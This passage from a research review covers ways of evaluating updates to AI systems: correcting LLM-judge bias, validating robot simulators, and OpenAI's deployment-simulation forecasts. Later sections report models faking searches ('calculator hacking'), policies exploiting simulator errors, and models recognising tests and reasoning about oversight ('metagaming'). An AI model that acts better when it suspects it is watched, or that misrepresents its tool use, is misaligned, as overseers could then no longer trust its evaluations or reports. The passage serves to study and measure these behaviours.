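The correction removes the judge's bias on outputs from the version the experts scored. An update changes the outputs and may change the bias, especially if the same judge also supplied the training reward. Subtracting the old version's bias from both versions' scores leaves the difference between them unchanged, so it doesn't improve the comparison.

A more elaborate form of reuse can do harm. The evaluator estimates once how often the judge passes good outputs and how often it passes bad ones, then uses these rates to convert any later judged score into a true one. The gap between the rates is Youden's index, *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The conversion is

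$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\text{judged pass rate} - \text{pass rate for bad outputs}}{J}$$

Suppose the judge passes 90% of the old version's good outputs and 30% of its bad ones, so that *J* is 0.6. The old version's true score is 50% and the new one's is 52%, but the new version's bad outputs look more convincing, and the judge passes 35% of them. The judged scores are 60% and 63.6%, an apparent gain of 3.6 points. Converting with the old rates puts the new version at 56%, a gain of 6 points, which is three times the real one. The conversion enlarges the effect of the change in the judge's behaviour because it divides that effect by 0.6.

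In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) measured how much this matters for real updates, using 20 pairs of successive versions of coding agents. All the agents had tried to fix the same 250 software faults from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks each fix by running the project's own tests. Three judge models scored each proposed fix given the fault but not the test results. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judge's errors measurably depended on the version. In eight, the judge's scores alone would have indicated an improvement that the tests did not establish.

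The raw judged difference was off by an average of 3.8 points, and converting it with the old version's error rates increased the average error to 19.5 points. The judges also passed a larger share of the failed fixes from stronger agents than from weaker ones, even on the same fault. This may be because a strong agent's failures look more like successes, though Li's data do not establish the cause. If the same pattern holds for a system's own updates, real progress would lead the judge to pass a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

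Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on difficult biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores showed Gemma 12.7 points behind. A conversion using shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded any advantage for Gemma. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. The judge's *J* for Gemma's answers was only about 0.09, and Fiedler advises caution about every estimate when the judge is that poor.

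The judge can change too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) finds that old and new versions of the same judge models give different scores to the same outputs. The evaluator can deal with this without collecting new labels, by running the new judge on outputs that experts have already labelled. Many monitoring tools regularly re-score such a fixed set to check that a judge is stable. But Li points out that the set contains only old outputs, so re-scoring it cannot show whether the judge treats outputs from a new version of the system differently.

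### Savings when comparing two versions

To estimate Δ, the evaluator can apply the correction to differences in score between the two versions. The evaluator runs both versions on the same cases and, for each case, subtracts the old version's score from the new one's, once with the experts' scores and once with the judge's. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of labels saved equals the squared correlation between these two differences.

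They tested the method on six sets of machine translations with human ratings. With one judge, intervals computed from its scores alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The corrected intervals contained it nearly 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. But with few labels, the standard test can produce false positives too often, because it estimates both the variance and the weight λ from the same small sample. In that case, Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences many times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

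The correlation between differences is often much lower than the correlation between scores. Two versions usually succeed and fail on mostly the same cases, and a judge that is good at telling easy cases from hard ones gets no credit for this once the scores are subtracted. It has to recognize the few cases on which the versions differ. Li derives a simple relation for a judge whose error rates are the same for both versions:

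$$\text{gain}_{\text{comparison}} = \text{gain}_{\text{single version}} \times \frac{1-r}{1-r_\varepsilon}$$

Here the gain is 1/(1 − ρ²) − 1, *r* is the correlation between the two versions' true results, and *r*<sub>ε</sub> is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. The formula also assumes that the true results have the same variance for both versions, and that the judge's errors do too. If *r* is 0.6 and the judge's errors are uncorrelated, the gain of 0.56 from the earlier example falls to about 0.22. The 200 labels are then worth about 245 for the comparison instead of 310.

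In Li's coding data, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would. Li still prefers collecting a small set of labels for both current versions to deciding from the judge alone.

### Calculating the number of labels in advance

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how many labels a study needs. If *n*<sub>0</sub> is the number needed without a judge, their formula for a single average or a paired difference amounts to

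$$n = \frac{1}{2}\left[\,n_0 - N + \sqrt{(n_0-N)^2 + 4N n_0(1-\rho^2)}\,\right]$$

When *N* is large, this is close to *n*<sub>0</sub>(1 − ρ²), so a judge with a squared correlation of 0.5 cuts the number of labels needed by about half.

Detecting the rise from 90% to 92% with paired versions took about 1,200 labelled cases. If the judge scores another 10,000 cases, and the differences it finds between the versions correlate with the true differences at 0.6, the number of labelled cases needed falls to 800. At a correlation of 0.3, it is still about 1,100. The evaluator has to guess the correlation beforehand or measure it in a pilot study. Adding judged cases helps little once there are 10 to 20 times as many of them as labelled cases, and the formula becomes unreliable below about 25 labels.

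Chen and colleagues tried their method on three medical datasets, using prediction models as the judge. The table shows the result for the best model on each dataset.

| What the study estimates | Squared correlation | Labels without predictions | Labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of two cell types in the pancreas | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
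| Frequency of melanoma in skin images | below 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

For the cells, the saving was smaller than the correlation would allow because only 500 unlabelled cells were available. For melanoma there was almost no saving, although the model had an AUROC of 0.83. Melanoma appeared in only 1.8% of the images, and at that rate most positive predictions are wrong. A judge that correctly classifies 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative ones saves 64% of the labels if half the cases are positive, but only about 11% if 1.8% are. Judges therefore save the smallest share of labels on rare, serious failures, which already need the largest samples.

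*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a similar calculation for human ratings. According to the paper, LLM judge ratings are an acceptable substitute when the stakes are low and the quality being rated is well defined, but expert ratings remain the standard for safety and mental health.

### Choosing the cases and the judges

Experts need not score a purely random sample. If the judge is reliable on some cases and erratic on others, labels on the erratic ones are more useful. Simply picking those cases would bias the estimate, so the evaluator gives each case a known probability π(*x*) of going to an expert and weights the labels accordingly:

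$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\tilde{s}_t + (s_t - \tilde{s}_t)\,\frac{\xi_t}{\pi(x_t)}\right]$$

*T* is the number of cases, and ξ is 1 if an expert scored the case and 0 if not. The judge's error on a scored case that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar cases that no expert saw.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best probability of sending each case to an expert for a given budget. This probability is proportional to the judge's typical error on that kind of case, up to a threshold beyond which every case goes to an expert. If the evaluator cannot predict where the judge will err, the best policy is to send cases to experts at a fixed rate. For the judge in the earlier example, if it costs a hundredth as much as an expert, that rate would be about one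 case in six. If the judge's errors are large compared with the variation in the true scores, experts should score every case.

In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1. Their method reached the target precision with about 40% of the usual budget. However, a stronger language model stood in for the human expert, and the method's settings came from earlier comparisons of other models. On a question-answering task with human labels, active choice did little better than labeling at a fixed rate, because the judge's estimated uncertainty hardly varied from case to case. Active choice would often have saved much more if the judge's actual errors had been known, so better estimates of a judge's uncertainty could make it more useful.

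When judges differ in price, the best mix depends on the budget. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often to consult each judge or group of judges. The best mix used mostly cheap judges when the budget was small and added more expensive ones as it grew. On the Chatbot Arena data, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked human preferences no better than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it was never the best single choice. In a test on mathematical proofs, letting the judge think for longer made it more accurate but did not remove its bias, so its verdicts still needed correction.

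*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas by choosing which judges to use and how likely it is to request an expert label for each case. Over 47 combinations of dataset, prices and budget, its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower on average than those from labels alone at the same cost. The tuned estimator with a single predictor gave intervals 5% to 8% narrower. The plain correction with the cheap predictor made them 5% wider, because the predictor's verdicts cost money and added noise.

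These figures leave out the labels needed to set up the method. If a system rarely changes, an evaluator can use the same set-up labels for many rounds of monitoring, but frequent updates may require new ones each time. When Brawand and colleagues artificially changed the mix of cases, setting up the method again on a smaller fresh sample did not consistently work better than keeping the old settings.

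## Testing in simulators of the physical world

A judge model can score a finished text, but a robot or a car acts step by step, and each action changes what its sensors pick up next. To test such a system without running it in the real world, an evaluator needs a simulator, a program that computes what each action leads to. The evaluator uses it to test the system's policy, the rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For a robot arm, the policy is typically a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Real trials are slow because someone has to put the objects back each time and watch the robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) that researchers typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 real trials.

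### How a simulator produces a score

A physics simulator stores the shape, position, mass and friction of every object. It draws what the robot's cameras would see, the policy responds with a movement, and the simulator calculates the resulting contacts and motion. This cycle repeats until the task is done or time runs out. Because the simulator stores every object's exact position, a simple rule can score the trial, for example by checking whether the cup is inside the bowl.

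Building such scenes by hand takes a lot of work, and the images often look unlike those from a real camera. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a real scene from a two-to-five-minute video. The software fits many small coloured discs to the video until drawing them from each camera position reproduces the frames. It then derives solid surfaces from the discs so that a physics engine can calculate contacts. A generative model turns photographs of the objects into three-dimensional copies. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. The images are realistic, but the physics is more approximate, using default values for contact and the user's estimates of the objects' weights.

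A video world model is a neural network that learns from recordings of robots, without explicit physics, to predict the next camera frame from the earlier frames and the robot's action. The policy responds to the predicted frame with a new action, which the model uses to predict the next frame. Because the resulting video has no stored object positions, a judge model has to score it. In *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), each trial starts from a real camera image and runs for 30 seconds, and the language model GPT-4o then rates the robot's progress from 0 to 5.

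Errors in a world model can build up, because each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next. If such an error makes an object vanish from the gripper, a judge that records only success or failure will count it against the policy. Jeon and colleagues have the judge check the wrist camera's view for glitches and score progress from the two fixed views, so the policy keeps credit for what it did before a glitch. These progress scores had a rank agreement of 0.97 with real results, compared with 0.92 for success-or-failure scores.

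### Replay and closed-loop simulation

A simpler way to test a self-driving car is to replay a recorded drive and see what the new version of the driving system would do. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this insufficient because the recorded traffic doesn't respond to what the new version does. Suppose another vehicle cut across three lanes and the recorded car braked. If the new version swerves instead, the recorded traffic carries on as before. The replay may show a crash that another driver would have avoided, or miss one that the swerve would have caused.

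In a closed-loop simulation, the surroundings react to the tested system. Waymo uses this kind of simulation for testing and for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The realism of the test depends on how the simulated drivers behave. If they give way more readily than real drivers, an update that makes the car more aggressive will look safer than it is.

Waymo scores the drives with an automated Critic, an AI system that looks for undesirable driving by checking safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort. It examines millions of road miles each week and tens of billions of miles in simulation, which leaves engineers free to work on the most complex cases. The company says that without it, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework." Using the same Critic in both settings also lets engineers compare how often it flags simulated and real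 drives. But the Critic is itself a judge model, so it needs checking against fresh human labels for each new version.

### Two measures of agreement

To validate a simulator, researchers run several policies both in it and on a real robot. Let *R<sub>i</sub>* be the real success rate of policy *i* and *S<sub>i</sub>* its success rate in the simulator. The first usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

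$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar{R})(S_i-\bar{S})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar{R})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar{S})^2}}$$

The correlation between simulator and real-world scores is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. A simulator that scores every policy 10 points too low can still have a correlation of 1.

The other measure is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, the evaluator looks at all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real gap among them, and then averages these gaps over the *N* policies:

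$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

A value of 0 means no serious ranking errors. Swapping two policies in the ranking raises the value only slightly if they are nearly equal, and more if one is much better than the other.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also rebuilds scenes from video. In one task, the robot had to open a trash can, throw in a cup and close the lid. Three policies succeeded in 48%, 20% and 0% of real trials, and in 4%, 0% and 0% of simulated ones. The simulator gave the last two the same score, although their real scores are 0.20 apart. The formula counts this tie as an error only for the worse of the two, so the MMRV is 0.20 / 3, or 0.067. The correlation is 0.91, but it depends on a single simulated success, since each policy had 25 trials. If that trial had failed, all three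 policies would have scored zero in simulation and the correlation would have been undefined.

### How well simulators have ranked robot policies

*SimFoundry*, *PolaRiS*, *RoboWorld* and *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) all report high correlations. *DREAM* describes a system that rebuilds a workspace to generate training data for it. In each case, the developers tested their own simulator.

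| Study | Type of simulator | Policies compared | Real trials | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Rebuilt scenes | 4 in each of 6 scenes | 20 per policy and scene | 0.9 on average |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | Rebuilt scenes | 3 to 5 on each of 7 tasks | 25 per policy and task | 0.911 on average |
| Sato and colleagues | Rebuilt scenes | 3 on each of 2 tasks | 15 per policy and task | 0.98 and 0.99 |
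| Jeon and colleagues | Video world model | 8 over many tasks | Scores from RoboArena, a public benchmark on real robots | 0.989 |

Sato and colleagues compared checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) from three different types of policy. The simulator ranked them correctly on both tasks, with an MMRV of 0, although most of its success rates were 7 to 14 points too low. This offset is small, since one success in 15 trials is 6.7 points. However, three policies make a weak test, because a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six, and three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores have a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven.

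RoboWorld's result rests on more evidence, with eight policies and 4,186 simulated trials, which took about 100 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor. Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a disaster site. The correlation with the RoboArena scores was still 0.970, so the policies kept roughly the order they have in ordinary rooms. Jeon and colleagues infer that the method can test robots for such places before deployment, but they ran no real robots there, so the correlation is no evidence that a robot's score in the simulated mine tunnel predicts how it would do in a real one.

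Existing simulators have done less well. On LIBERO, a popular hand-built benchmark, Jain and colleagues found that nearly all their policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some did well on the real robot and others did poorly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators, using five policies, nine tasks, 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM.

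The correlation also depended on what the researchers changed. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0.99 when they reworded the instructions but only 0.24 when they altered the lighting or the camera image. An evaluator who had validated VLA-Arena on reworded instructions would have little reason to trust it for judging an update meant to help a robot see in poor light.

### The dispute over adapting policies to the simulator

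Jain and colleagues found that when they tested existing policies in PolaRiS without further training, the correlation was too low to rank them. They think the main cause is small visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects. To check this, they had the policy control a real robot while seeing simulated images, and the results suggested that the images were the largest source of error. They therefore train every policy briefly before the test, on data that includes about 350 demonstrations from 15 simulated scenes not used for testing. A few hundred training steps raised the correlation considerably, but too many lowered it again.

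Ranawaka and colleagues test policies without adapting them. On the same seven tasks, they report an average correlation for SimFoundry that is more than 0.59 higher than for PolaRiS, where correlations on individual tasks ranged from −0.40 to 0.82. This comparison leaves out adaptation, which PolaRiS's developers consider essential. A policy that Ranawaka and colleagues adapted to PolaRiS succeeded more often there than the unadapted one, but they excluded it because their protocol covers only unadapted policies. SimFoundry is clearly better for unadapted policies on these tasks, but whether it is better than PolaRiS with adaptation remains open.

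*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* supports a small amount of adaptation. Light training in REALM raised its average sim-and-real correlation from 0.79 to 0.88, and 10 demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator was worse than with no adaptation at showing which kinds of change hurt a policy most.

Adaptation can also hide the effect of an update to a learning system, because the evaluator scores an adapted copy of each version. The extra training could repair a fault that the update introduced or wipe out a small gain. Giving the old and new versions the same extra training makes the comparison fairer but does not remove this risk.

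### Why a high correlation can miss a small update

Suppose the simulator's score equals the real score plus an error that varies from policy to policy and is unrelated to how good the policy is. If σ<sub>R</sub> is the standard deviation of the real scores and σ<sub>e</sub> that of the error, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

The same simulator error can produce a high or low correlation between simulated and real scores, depending on how much the real scores vary. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 3 points. For policies from different laboratories, whose real scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 20/√(400 + 9), or about 0.99. For successive versions of one system, whose real scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 2/√(4 + 9), or about 0.55.

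If a new version is truly 2 points better than the old one, this simulator will rank the old one higher about one time in three. Running more simulated trials won't help, because that only reduces the effect of chance within the simulator. But successive versions are similar, so the simulator may misjudge both by nearly the same amount, and the shared error would then cancel out in the comparison. The evaluator has to measure whether this happens.

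In Ranawaka and colleagues' dish-stacking task, two policies succeeded in every real trial, but their simulated success rates were 34% and 64%. Had they been successive versions, the simulator would have indicated a gain of 30 percentage points where the robot showed none, though the task may have been too easy to reveal a real difference. The two usual measures of agreement between simulated and real results barely reflect this discrepancy. The correlation for the task was 0.88, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0 because the real gap between the two policies was zero.

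In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing updates. They ran intermediate and final checkpoints of four policies on four tasks, with 20 starting positions per task, in a video world model and on a real robot. Scores in the two settings were strongly correlated, though the simulator's were slightly too high on three of the tasks. The researchers conclude only that a policy that does substantially better in the simulator is likely to do better in reality. Checkpoints from different stages of training can be far apart in quality, so this result provides little evidence that the simulator can detect a two-point gain.

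A more direct check would be to test several successive versions of the same system both in the simulator and on real robots, then calculate the correlation between simulated and real scores for those versions alone. This takes far more real trials than robot researchers usually run. With 25 trials and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the real score is 10 percentage points, so a simulator error of 3 points would be impossible to detect.

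### Pairing real and simulated trials

When real trials are scarce, an evaluator can use them to correct a simulator's results. SureSim, developed by Badithela and colleagues, is prediction-powered inference with a simulator in place of the judge model. The evaluator draws situations from the field, builds a simulated copy of each and runs the policy in all the copies. The evaluator also runs real trials in a small random share of the situations and uses the paired real and simulated results to correct the simulated average.

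The pairs have to match closely for this to work well. Badithela and colleagues use the same object, the same starting position and the same random seed in both trials. Because tiny differences in placement can still decide whether a grasp succeeds, they run each simulated trial from 20 points within a two-centimetre square around the real starting position and average the results.

In one experiment, a policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate was tested on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Using the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by about 25%. For a larger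 policy that could handle many objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction about 20%.

In that second test, the object started in one of four positions. The fourth was harder than the others, both in the simulator and in reality. When the researchers left it out, the correlation dropped to −0.05, and adding simulations no longer narrowed the interval. The simulator had apparently captured little more than that one position was harder than the rest.

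More simulated results cannot make up for a poor match between simulated and real scores. In the test with all four positions, Badithela and colleagues drew up to 50,000 simulated results, with repetition, but the benefit levelled off within the first 5,000. After that, precision depended on how much the real and simulated scores differed within the 60 pairs.

The method also assumes that the paired and unpaired situations come from the same population. In these experiments, the researchers gathered the real objects but took most of the extra simulated objects from a collection of digital models, which they filtered for similar shapes and categories. If the digital objects were easier to grasp, the estimate would be too high.

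### Training and testing in the same simulator

Training can raise a simulated score by improving real ability or by exploiting the simulator's errors. If the simulated objects have too much friction, for example, a policy can learn a loose grip that holds in the simulator but drops real objects. Reinforcement learning is especially likely to find such errors because it keeps whatever behaviour raises the score.

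Choosing the best of many versions has a similar effect. If 100 versions are equally good and the simulator's error varies between them with a standard deviation of 3 points, the one that scores highest will appear, on average, about 7.5 points better than the rest.

Ranawaka and colleagues trained two versions of the model π<sub>0.5</sub> to put a marker in a drawer, one on real demonstrations and the other on simulated ones. The first succeeded in 20% of simulated trials and 60% of real ones, while the second succeeded in 60% of simulated trials and 20% of real ones. An evaluator relying on the simulator would have chosen the version that was 40 percentage points worse in real trials. Another policy, trained only in simulation, completed the trash can task on a two-armed robot in 97% of simulated trials and none of the real ones.

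These policies learned by imitating demonstrations, so the gap may come from familiarity with the simulated images and movements, and does not prove that they exploited particular errors in the physics. Simulated training can also work well in real use. On the dish-stacking task, π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded in 96% of real trials after training on simulated data alone. Wang and colleagues found that policies trained on demonstrations from their world model did about as well as those trained on real demonstrations. But if one version has trained more in the simulator than another, simulator results can be biased towards it.

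One precaution is to keep some scenes for testing only, as Jain and colleagues do. But scenes in the same simulator share its physics, so a loose grip that works in one will probably work in the others. A second simulator with a different physics engine gives a more independent test, and paired real-world trials test the new version directly.

### Do simulated miles show that a car is safe?

*对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026) is an interview for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai with Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the 2007 Turing Award. Sifakis dismisses an American company's claim that it has driven 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. In his view, such a number means nothing unless the company links simulated miles to real ones and states the test conditions, including the weather, the roads and the vehicle's configuration.

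Sifakis thinks the deeper problem is that engineers have no coverage criterion for self-driving cars, as they do for conventional software. Such a criterion would let them show that their tests include every kind of dangerous situation. He counts about 15 basic driving manoeuvres. Developers can check each one separately, but they must also check the combinations, which is much harder. Sifakis has a stake in the industry because he is chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis. His demand for a coverage criterion applies to Caocao's cars too.

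The developers' case starts from how rare the worst situations are. Waymo argues that some of them are very difficult to test on the road and that no company can find them all there, whereas a closed-loop simulation can reveal some before a real car meets them. (It also cites its safety record on the road, which is evidence of a different kind.)

Much of the disagreement is about whether simulations are for finding faults or for showing that a car is safe. If a simulated car hits a cyclist, engineers can examine the case and decide whether the fault is real. They can do this without a coverage criterion, even if simulated miles are not equivalent to real ones. The absence of crashes is much harder to interpret, because it may mean that the car is safe, that the simulated traffic is too forgiving, or that the dangerous situations never came up. Sifakis's objection to relying on crash-free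 simulated miles therefore holds however many billions of them a company adds. Pairing simulated drives with real ones, as SureSim does for robots, could supply part of the link he asks for, but it would give an average over the situations sampled and no assurance about the others.

### Generating rare dangers and reweighting them

Most miles in ordinary simulated driving are uneventful. Accelerated testing generates dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road, then corrects for this with importance weights, which are also used to adjust old labelled cases to a new mix of cases. The weight of a situation is its frequency on the road divided by its frequency in the simulator.

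Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and the tested system crashes in 1% of these cases and never otherwise, so it crashes once per million drives. An evaluator would have to simulate about 100 million ordinary drives to observe 100 crashes, but only about 10,000 drives if every one includes a dangerous cut-in. Each crash is then weighted by 1/10,000, the frequency of such cut-ins in ordinary driving. The estimated crash rate is again one per million drives, with a standard error of about 10% of that rate.

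The evaluator can also use the simulator to search for dangerous situations. The program starts with ordinary situations, keeps the ones that came closest to a crash, and generates more like them over several rounds. The weights remain valid as long as the program records how likely it was to generate each situation. But if it rarely generates a situation that is fairly common on the road, the weight for that situation becomes very large, and a single crash there can dominate the estimate. The estimate also omits any danger that the program never generates.

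Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used importance sampling to put statistical confidence bounds on the safety of a self-driving policy. They warn that these bounds can be biased because the real distribution of situations is hard to model. If dangerous cut-ins really happen on one drive in 5,000, the estimate in the example is half what it should be.

An error of this kind cancels out in a comparison of two versions only if the versions differ in a single type of situation. Say an update lowers the crash rate in cut-ins from 1% to 0.5% but raises the rate from 1% to 2% when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The first change prevents one crash in every two million drives. If pedestrians step out like this on one drive in 20,000, the second change causes as many crashes as the first prevents. If they do so more often, the update makes the car more dangerous.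 The simulator can estimate the four crash rates, but how often pedestrians step out like this has to be measured on real roads.

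## Replaying recorded use, synthetic test cases and simulated users

A chatbot's developer can tell how often each situation comes up from the logs of what people asked. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which uses such logs to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried it on releases of the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4).

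### How deployment simulation works

The evaluator draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. The candidate model is given each conversation up to and including the sampled message and writes the next reply. Suppose a user asked for the population of Lyon and then for a comparison with Marseille. If the second message is sampled, the candidate receives the first question, the current model's answer and the second question, and it answers only the second question.

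An automated audit then searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A judge model with fixed instructions also checks every reply for known kinds. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 known kinds, including invented facts, false claims of having finished a task, and hateful content. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast rate for that fault. The researchers freeze the forecasts before the release, then run the same judge on real conversations with the new model after it.

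The candidate model writes only one reply because the user's later messages were responses to the old model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But a single reply can't show whether the user would have got what they wanted by the end of the conversation. Another limitation is that the method estimates rates of misbehaviour, which are only one part of the true score.

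If the candidate has trained on the conversations in the replay, it may handle them better than new ones, so the evaluator has to keep some conversations out of training for the replay.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI also had a conventional test for nine kinds of disallowed content, called Challenging Prompts, which used real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Over three model changes, there were 27 changes in real rates to predict, one for each kind of content at each model change. In 13 of them, the rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where it had found no violations by any model and so gave no direction. Across all 27 changes, deployment simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging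 Prompts in 16.

Forecasting the size of a rate was harder. The table shows how often the simulation came closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than two alternatives did. One was an estimate from Challenging Prompts, and the other assumed the rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's.

| Simulation closer than | All behaviours | Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
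| Assuming no change | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Averaged over all 20 behaviours, the simulation did not beat assuming that nothing had changed (p = 0.66). It was better for behaviours that had changed a lot and worse for the others, because the simulation makes errors even when the model's behaviour stays the same. This is discouraging for a system that learns continually, because small, frequent updates would mostly produce small changes.

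Across three releases, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to get when the rates range from about 1 to over 300 per 100,000 replies.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The second set clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006), but the first did not (p = 0.13). After seeing the results, the researchers corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, which raised the second set's p-value to 0.047. They do not treat the corrected result as confirmation.

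The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

The method did better at discovering this behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model. This is only one example, and the fault was fairly common. Rarer faults require very large samples. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 conversations contains about 20 cases, and chance typically moves that number by four or five. Reliably detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 would take about 780,000 separate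 conversations per version. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in samples of this size.

### Unrealistic environment or outdated conversations

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the real one, or because people now bring different conversations. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own recent conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

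$$\frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}} = \frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{own}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}$$

Here *r*<sub>forecast</sub> is the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, and *r*<sub>own</sub> is the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's. The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the environment, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same in both rates. The second measures the effect of using outdated conversations.

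The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that served real users. If they are right, later forecasts should be better.

The age of the recorded conversations still matters. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions caused some of the weekly variation. The team sampled from a long period and now thinks the most recent traffic might have worked better.

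Neither ratio accounts for the judge's mistakes, because the same judge scored the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half the invented facts in both, the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice the forecast. For faults such as deception, the judge also relies on the model's written reasoning. If the model stopped revealing its intentions there, both rates would fall even if its behavior hadn't improved.

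### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript as real use or a test. One monitor looked for statements in the model's reasoning that it was being evaluated, and another looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work.

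| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against its overseers) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

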